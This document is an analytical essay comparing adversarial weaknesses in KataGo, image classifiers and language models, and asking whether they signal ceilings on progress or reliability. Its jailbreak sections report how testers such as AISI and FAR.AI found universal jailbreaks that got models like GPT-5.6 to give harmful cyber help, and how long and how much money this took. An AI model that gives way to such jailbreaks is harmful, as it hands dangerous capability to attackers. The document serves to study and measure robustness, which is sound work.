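| Meaning of "superhuman" | KataGo in 2022, with enough search |
|---|---|
| It beats the best people when they play ordinary Go. | Almost certainly yes, judging by its estimated rating. |
| On ordinary boards, it judges positions better than any person. | Almost certainly yes, since this is a large part of its strength. |
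| It beats every person, including those who have studied its weaknesses. | No, because Pelrine and others beat it with the ring attack. |
| It never throws away a win that an ordinary player could have saved. | No, because it repeatedly let opponents capture rings that it could have saved. |

The July 2026 match is evidence for the first meaning. Most people in the Go world had thought Shin would do well to win even one game with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). 강 reported that Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points. That was still several points less than the head start was worth. Morse estimated that even a perfect player who did not know KataGo's particular weaknesses would gain at most about 14 points on it over a game. The estimate would not hold without that condition, because an amateur who knows one of those weaknesses can win after giving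 KataGo nine stones.

Morse said that Shin did not use the ring trick and that the trick's obvious forms no longer work, though he expected KataGo to have many other weaknesses. He found them uninteresting, because any player makes mistakes that a determined opponent could find, and developers can train KataGo on each one. This attitude is reasonable for someone who wants to know how well KataGo plays Go, but a poor one for someone relying on the program against an opponent who has a reason to look for its mistakes.

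The third meaning may also be too strict for human champions to meet. The forum post's author expected that an adversary trained against Carlsen would find flaws that only another elite grandmaster could exploit. KataGo's flaw was unusual because it was simple enough for an amateur to exploit.

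## What happened in image recognition after adversarial examples were found?

Many separate groups have attacked and defended image classifiers since 2013, whereas the tests on Go programs cover a few years and come mostly from one research group. In that time, classifiers have become almost perfect on some standard tests even though nobody has removed their vulnerability to adversarial examples, which is strong evidence against a progress ceiling. Their accuracy under attack has also improved, but slowly and at great expense.

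### Turning pictures into ostriches

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a wrong label of their choosing. Treat a picture x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for it and l the label the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for the change r that

minimises ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value in x + r still between 0 and 1

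Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so the researchers used an approximate search.

One of their targets was AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They displayed pictures that AlexNet had labelled correctly, each beside an altered copy that looked the same to a person. AlexNet labelled every altered copy "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 of the full brightness range, or less than two of the 255 steps that computers use for brightness. They chose the displayed pictures at random, and the method had worked on every picture and every network they tried.

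Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so strong that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still identified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Testing a classifier on noisy pictures would therefore not have revealed the problem.

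### What a robust accuracy figure means

To compare defences, researchers have to agree on an attack budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change each picture. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Its usual budget lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget.

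Nobody can try every permitted change to a picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that testers instead run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures on which all of them fail. This count is an upper bound on the number of pictures that withstand every permitted change, because a better attack might succeed on some of those counted.

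The RobustBench leaderboard has ranked defences this way with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper describing it, also invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks. Those results have shown that several defences are weak. One from 2020, called k-winners-take-all, kept 18.5% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 7.4% against a more persistent version of the same kinds of attack. An adaptive attack reduced a related model's accuracy to 0.16%. Two other defences, accepted at major conferences in 2019 and 2020, score below 0.3%.

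Recent corrections have been smaller. A 2024 method called MeanSparse scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, which would be the record, but a tailored attack cut that to 73.1%. Plain adversarial training has held up better. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 categories, the best network dates from 2023, and a new attack published in 2024 lowered its score only from 42.67% to 42.66%. Adversarial training has given image recognition partial robustness that later attacks have hardly reduced, at least within the agreed budget, whereas in Go each new adversary won most of its games against a network that had beaten the previous adversary.

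### Two lines since 2012

In the annual ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. In 2012, before Szegedy and colleagues published their attack, all five of the winning program's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of pictures. The winner's failure rate fell to 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017, the contest's last year. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best accuracy on unaltered pictures in CIFAR-10 is now about 100%.

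Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 started from nothing. These entries from RobustBench, dated by publication, set successive records or came close to doing so:

| Date | Robust accuracy | The same network's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 0% | 94.8% |
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| Mid-2019 | 53.1% | 84.9% |
| Late 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| October 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| March 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
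| 2023 | 70.7% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 15 points between 2018 and the end of 2019, then by about eight points from October 2020 to mid-2024. No later entry appears to have beaten Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues wrote that neural networks were "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". CIFAR-10 is also an easy test. On CIFAR-100, the network with 42.7% robust accuracy gets 75.2% of ordinary pictures right.

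The undefended network in the table's first row labels almost 95% of new photographs correctly, yet an attacker can make it mislabel any of them, so a successful attack is weak evidence about ordinary skill. If the flaw held back ordinary accuracy, scores should have levelled off until someone removed it, but they rose close to their maximum while the flaw remained. A nearly perfect score on one collection of photographs doesn't show that a classifier can cope with unfamiliar ones. Its competence may therefore be shallow, but that doesn't support the forecast that scores would stop rising.

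### What forecasters expected

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One of the four was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the others measuring ordinary performance, so the contest recorded what informed people expected of both before they knew the answer. The first year's results were:

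| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in specialised subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Only robustness fell short of the forecasts. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. The first RobustBench entry above their 2022 robustness forecast is from 2023.

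The forecasts missed by very different amounts. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. The robustness result was lower than they expected but within the range they considered plausible. The record on MATH jumped from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due, so the contest would have looked quite different if it had ended a day earlier.

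The following year's results make it less likely that the earlier result depended on a lucky date. By June 2023, the best scores had risen by about 19 points each, to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, while the robustness record had risen by about four points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in a separate tournament also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

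These errors are good evidence that capability can advance faster than robustness, but weaker evidence of a reliability ceiling. Percentage points on different tests are not comparable, and companies had much stronger commercial reasons to improve language models than to defend a classifier of tiny photographs. Robust accuracy also rose, though more slowly than people had guessed.

### Why has the weakness lasted?

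An adversarial example made to fool one image classifier often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. Changes designed for one network made a smaller network misread 20.3% of the digits, while larger random noise caused it no errors. These shared errors are hard to explain if a classifier resembles a hastily written program that passes its tests and has bugs everywhere else. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that separate sloppy programs are unlikely to contain the same bug.

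Ilyas and colleagues offered a better explanation. Their experiment with deliberately mislabelled pictures showed that the patterns attackers manipulate are real signs of what is in a picture. They defined a feature as any number f(x) that a classifier can compute from a picture. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to indicate the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each picture. Ordinary training rewards the use of every useful feature, including those that an attacker can easily reverse. Different networks learn many of the same fragile features because they train on similar photographs, which is why an attack designed for one network can also fool another.

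Ilyas and colleagues also built a set of training pictures that kept mainly the features a robust classifier relied on. A new classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was meaningfully resistant to attack, so the weakness comes partly from the features in the data. On this account there is no reason to expect a ceiling on progress, since the fragile features help classify ordinary pictures. Robustness will stay poor as long as training rewards any feature that improves accuracy, but the training could change.

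Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that training a model to resist adversarial examples can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their argument uses an artificial task. As an illustration, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 10,000 weak features each equal 0.03 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

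If an attacker shifts every value by 0.06, each weak feature's 0.03 becomes −0.03, and their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1. A designer can therefore build a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time on ordinary inputs but almost always wrong under attack, or one that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time in both cases.

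No cleverer design avoids the choice. If the strong feature is right with probability p, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

for any classifier whose ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ. With p at 0.95, a classifier that scores 99% on ordinary inputs can score at most 19% under attack, and more data would not help.

This theorem sets a real ceiling on how accurate and robust a system can be at once. Ordinary accuracy alone can rise as high as the weak features allow, so the theorem doesn't support a ceiling on progress. It also applies only to data with this structure, and nobody knows how closely photographs resemble it. The RobustBench record suggests that at least some of the trade-off is avoidable. Between 2018 and 2024, the ordinary accuracy of the most robust network rose from 87.1% to 93.7%, while its robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points. Some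 entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one, and the best of these scores 95.2% on ordinary pictures and 69.7% under attack. Undefended classifiers still do better on ordinary pictures, reaching nearly 100%.

### Would more computing power close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how far adversarial training could go if researchers kept enlarging it. This kind of training is expensive. With the usual ten-step attack on each picture, a round of training costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on computer-generated pictures of varying number and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect training pictures, it reduces to

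L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The terms with N and D shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E does not shrink, so it represents the errors that no amount of scaling would remove.

After converting loss into accuracy, they estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%. Getting close to that would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. Their own record network used more than 10^21, so gaining the remaining 16 points would take hundreds of millions of times as much computing power. But better methods have also helped. They beat the previous record by about one point, with a network less than a third of the size and no extra training compute,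 by balancing network size against data more carefully.

The plateau is an extrapolation far beyond any network yet trained, and it assumes one family of convolutional networks and one style of training. It is still the most direct evidence about a reliability ceiling in image recognition. It suggests that scaling up current methods will not produce robustness at an affordable cost, but leaves open whether a different method could.

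Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why the limit should be 90% and not 100%. Their record network had failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the team tried to label those pictures, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the original versions. The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because after the attack they no longer clearly showed an object of the original kind. One attacked picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to the labelers. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the labelers chose the same wrong label as the network.

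If people labeled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure depends on that assumption and on three people who knew what the study was about. It also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scores 79.5% and the human estimate rises to 96.5%. So part of the apparent ceiling comes from invalid pictures in the test, but the best network still scores 17 points below the human estimate.

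### Pictures that sway people too

Adversarial examples can affect human judgement too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that pictures designed to fool ordinary classifiers also led people into errors, but only when people had very little time to look. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues also found an effect on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Bartoldson and colleagues note that attacks on robust networks affect people more strongly, and extra time may not help. The stronger effect makes sense if robust networks rely on features that people also use, since the attacker then has to change something a person would notice.

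These results weaken the claim that adversarial errors prove a system lacks human concepts, because people can make some of the same errors. But a person with time to look usually still classifies nearly all the images correctly after a change that makes an undefended classifier get every one wrong.

### Regions that fill the space of pictures

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to a category, which they call its perceptual manifold. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network gave a category such as "cat" a probability of at least 90%, and repeated this many times. Then they estimated the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its pictures vary. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one category vary in only about 10 to 20 ways, but for an undefended network the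 "cat" set had about 3,060 dimensions, and most of its pictures look like noise to a person.

A set with that many dimensions fills almost all of the space of possible pictures, so every photograph of a dog has a nearby picture that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension grows from very low to the maximum. This would explain how one network can have 94.8% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy. Ordinary tests use real photographs, which occupy a tiny part of the space, and attackers can use the rest.

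Training on far more varied data did not remove the problem. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, had sets of similarly high dimension, and its set for a meaningless string of letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets of lower dimension, as the explanation predicts, but even the most robust networks had sets of far higher dimension than humans. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires shrinking these sets to roughly the human dimension. A correlation across 18 networks cannot establish that, since adversarial training might reduce the dimension and improve robustness without one causing the other. If they are right, better scores on ordinary photographs will never be enough to make a classifier robust, because those scores depend on only a small part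 of the space an attacker can search.

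## Do jailbreaks keep working as language models grow more capable?

Testers can still jailbreak the most capable language models. This now takes skilled people hours instead of minutes for some models and some kinds of forbidden request, but it is still easy for others.

Unlike the image classifiers, language models are trained to refuse forbidden requests, and many developers also run separate filters that can block requests or answers. If jailbreaks become harder to find, the cause may be a better model or better filters, and only an improvement in the model itself could mean that capability brings robustness.

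### What government testers have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers, with the companies' cooperation, and pass on what they find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested, and that the jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

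The effort needed for a jailbreak did increase. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. Part of the gap arose because a publicly known attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack. That is still a real improvement, because a novice can copy a public attack, but AISI expected that a novice would take far longer than its own experts to develop a new one.

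Two systems are too few to establish a trend, though, and the hours depend on the testers' skill and prior knowledge. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, called hours a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). Davies also said that the team had come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders had made progress, and that a solution was still a long way off.

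AISI's best-known results from 2026 concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours, apparently for the same test. In July, AISI also reported universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

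| System | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The 2026 figures show no further 40-fold rise, but they concern a different kind of request. AISI thinks areas with few harmless uses are easier to defend, because developers can block more requests without hindering ordinary users. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, since people who repair software also look for its weaknesses. Davies said in 2025 that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. If those other requests included cyber ones, six hours in 2026 would be a considerable improvement.

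People without AISI's experience also get past safeguards. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. All four refused at first, but the testers then obtained information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. The office ran only four tests, across two scenarios, so the results show that such failures happen but not how often.

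The Chinese company DeepSeek's models have become more capable but show little sign of becoming harder to jailbreak. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that an attack on DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro.

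### Large differences between leading models

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four companies' leading models and estimated how much it would cost to find a jailbreak. The testers sent several hundred thousand prompts using an automated toolkit of known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

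The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models. An attacker using the toolkit could break Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area, and $24 was enough for cyber requests alone. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that finding one this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000, about 240 times the $58 needed for Grok.

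These figures measure how hard it is for an attacker making little effort to find an attack with one set of tools. For some models, an expert who learned from early successes could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a model that passed the test may be vulnerable to others.

The four models were not matched for capability, so differences in capability could explain part of the gap. AISI's results provide a better comparison. The model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for others was equally capable in both cases, but its developer had put more work into defending against biological requests. AISI also found that recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak for the same kind of request.

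By late 2026, the leading models resisted most individual jailbreak attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security start-up Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released at about the same time, they are 5.7% and 6.2%.

A low success rate per attempt protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of at least one success after 50 attempts, because 0.986^50 is about 0.49. At 5.7%, reaching similar odds would take 12 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests are harder than others. A company can also ban a user who keeps trying, and one success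 is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

Capability could explain part of the gap between OpenAI and Google. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combined tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's best model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, 50. But Gray Swan's public contest in November suggests that a company's most resistant model does not have to be its most capable. The contest included 24 models, and attacks succeeded in 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Terra, from a cheaper line of OpenAI models below its flagships, was the hardest to break.

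A model can also achieve a low jailbreak success rate by refusing too many requests. To avoid rewarding this, the safety index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones. One of the index's five tests checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreaking techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The firm tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open models without safety filters, because an attacker who downloads a model can do the same. When an open model scores below a closed one, the missing filters may be part of the reason.

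### Why AISI broke GPT-5.6 and the leaderboard did not

AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 when FAR.AI published its leaderboard. Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, reported that the jailbreaks could get the model to carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. AISI had often developed the jailbreaks within hours.

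The two results are compatible because the tests were so different. FAR.AI automatically combined known techniques, which is close to a fixed attack, while AISI's experts studied this system and adapted their attacks to it. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks also mattered in Go and image recognition.

AISI also had privileged access to GPT-5.6, and Kahn thought this had probably sped up the work. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that AISI could test others separately. An ordinary attacker has none of this access, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need more time than AISI did.

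Timing may also have mattered. AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its release on 9 July, and OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, so it may have tested a slightly better defended system. AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Stanislav Fort, who studied perceptual manifolds with Salvatore and Ganguli, told Fortune that such fixes block only particular attacks, not the whole category. KataGo's developer had the same problem in Go, where fixes blocked particular attacks that used rings of stones but left others open.

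Claude Fable 5 was also vulnerable. Researchers at Amazon had jailbroken it within days of its release in June, which led to its temporary withdrawal. The leaderboard's two best models had therefore both failed against other testers within about two months of FAR.AI's test.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 GPU-days on slower processors for the adversaries in the nine rounds of Go training. Human experts still found jailbreaks that the search had missed or that OpenAI had not blocked after the search found them.

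### Do more capable models resist better?

When Davies began this work, some people expected that smarter models would understand what an attacker was trying to do and refuse to help. AISI tested this by comparing models' capability with their resistance to attack. It measured capability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and resistance by the average success rate of attacks selected from a public contest it had run with Gray Swan.

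More capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly better, but the correlation was weak. In a linear fit, differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies contrasted this slight improvement with the 40-fold difference between the two systems in AISI's biological tests, and attributed that difference to companies' targeted investment.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents (models that can use tools and act for a user). More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. They too found little connection between a model's resistance to these attacks and its size, capability or the amount of computation it used to answer.

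The correlation is good evidence that greater capability did not reliably make the models of 2025 more robust, but it cannot show that capability has no effect. If AISI's comparison covered about 19 models, an R² of 0.097 could easily arise by chance with no real relationship, and a moderately strong relationship could also produce it. The models were all fairly capable, and a narrow range of capability makes any link harder to see. Davies called GPQA a flawed measure. The contest also tested agents on many kinds of rule-breaking, while AISI tested biological safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks in that one area.

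AISI pointed out that a more capable model could even be easier to attack if its developer does not improve the defences to match. A filter much weaker than the model it protects may miss things the model understands in a conversation.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models tried to jailbreak one another, in more than 500 pairings of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable model is therefore safer from an attacker that doesn't improve. But attackers can use new models too, and if both sides improve equally, the gap between them stays the same, which could explain why jailbreaks keep working as models get better.

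### Larger models and longer reasoning

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, which makes the effect of capability hard to isolate. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Tseng and Gleave from the Go research, 2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing models from the same family that differ mainly in size. The largest had more than 10 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models for simple classification tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them with varying amounts of computing power.

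Without training for robustness, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Adversarial training helped models of every size, and larger models needed fewer examples of attacks. But training on each example takes more computing power in a larger model, so smaller models gained more robustness for the same computing power.

Howe and colleagues also found that, for every model they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from extra adversarial training. But the gap narrowed as models grew, and they thought defenders might eventually have the advantage if the trend continued. This is evidence against assuming that attackers must always win, although it comes from small models doing simple tasks and relies on extrapolation.

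A model can also use more computing power while it answers by reasoning for longer, which resembles giving KataGo more visits. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects models from attacks, using two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for these tasks. In many of the tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

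Longer reasoning helped most clearly in tasks with a definite right answer, such as arithmetic, where an attacker tries to make the model get the answer wrong. It helped less with some harmful requests, because it can be unclear whether the developer's rules forbid an answer. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but does not necessarily settle what an unclear rule requires, and jailbreaks often involve unclear rules.

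The benefit may also depend on keeping the reasoning private. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Tong Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can make smaller open models more robust. But when an attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, because there was more text in which harmful content could appear.

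Reasoning therefore improves robustness under some conditions, as search did in Go, but it has not made the strongest models safe from jailbreaks. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6, a reasoning model far more capable than o1-preview.

### Better models or better safeguards?

Most of the measured gains seem to come from work that companies did to stop misuse. AISI credits extra training in how to apply safety rules, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. The extra training changes the model itself, so added filters do not account for all of the gains. This training may also work better in a model that reasons well, but a company has to choose to do it, and a more capable model does not acquire the same resistance automatically.

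OpenAI's test results suggest that its models' own refusals did not generally improve over several generations, even as the models became more capable. The company tests its models on difficult examples from real use, without the filters used in public products. On requests about violent crime, GPT-5.1 avoided giving an unsafe answer 95.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 93.4% of the time. For non-violent crime, the figures were 99.0% and 98.7%. However, these examples are not all jailbreaks, and scores so close to 100% leave little room for improvement.

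The layers around the model changed much more. For GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's internal activity in sensitive areas and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The safeguards also block some harmless users, so OpenAI lets them retry on a less capable model. This tradeoff resembles the one between robustness and capability in image recognition, except that here the safeguards make the product less useful without making the underlying model less capable.

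GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, provides a more direct test because OpenAI's models had become more capable but in some ways less resistant to jailbreaks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed this decline in Astra and Sol and changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz thought the change had only partly solved the problem.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the model from its filters more clearly, because the biosecurity organisation tested several versions of the same underlying model. An early version without the biological filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening, although earlier models without filters, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused them more often. Every version with the full safeguards refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version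 that refused every request in the test even without the filters. The results show that filters can hide a decline in the model's own refusals, and that targeted work can reverse the decline within weeks. They don't show how well the model or its filters would resist jailbreaks, because the requests were not jailbreak attempts.

Added layers of defence only help where the developer controls them. Someone who downloads an open model can switch off its filters and cheaply undo its refusal training, and the developer cannot fix copies people already have. Davies estimated that open models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. As open models become more capable, this difference will remain unless developers find defences much harder to remove. AISI saw early promise in keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

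### Capability kept rising

Models became much better at ordinary tasks while testers kept jailbreaking one after another. In late 2023, AISI found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year of experience. By late 2025 they completed about half, and one model had completed some tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, the best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to more than 40%.

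The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks, shows a similar rise across many subjects. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above that trend.

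A test from AISI shows how much models' cyber skills have improved since 2023. The institute built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and asked models to break into it without help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released four months earlier, had never succeeded. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra initial access. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the test measured their skill, not what a member of the public could get them to do. In mathematics, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, in November 2026. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

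Scores rose steeply through several generations of models that testers could jailbreak, which is strong evidence against a progress ceiling, at least up to late 2026. Jailbreaks are a poor basis for predicting a plateau, because a failure to refuse is not a mistake about the subject. Other weaknesses, such as errors in reasoning, would better test whether a lack of understanding limits progress.

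The evidence for a reliability ceiling is mixed. AISI's unbroken run of successes fits such a ceiling, and more capable models have not been reliably harder to break. But a ceiling also implies that the effort an attack requires never rises much, and for the best-defended models it has. Almost anyone can use a publicly known attack that takes 10 minutes, but not one that takes an expert seven hours to invent. FAR.AI also spent money on known techniques and failed to get past the two strongest systems.

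The best way to settle the question would be for equally skilled testers with the same access to try to jailbreak each new generation of models for the same kind of request, and to publish how long it took. For biological requests, AISI has published such a comparison for only one pair of systems. For cyber requests, testers needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, so there is no sign yet that the time needed is still rising.

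## Do attacks on language models show that their competence is shallow?

A successful ring attack makes KataGo lose the game, while a successful jailbreak may get a language model to give an excellent answer to a question that its developer wanted it to refuse.

### Failed safeguards and failed tasks

A jailbreak is a failure of a model's safeguards. Similarly, a burglar who talks a locksmith into opening the wrong house exposes a weakness in how the locksmith judges customers, not in how the locksmith opens locks. A Go program that loses a ring of stones, however, fails at the task itself, because it plays badly when its goal is to win. Evidence of shallow competence has to come from how well a system uses the skill that its scores are meant to measure.

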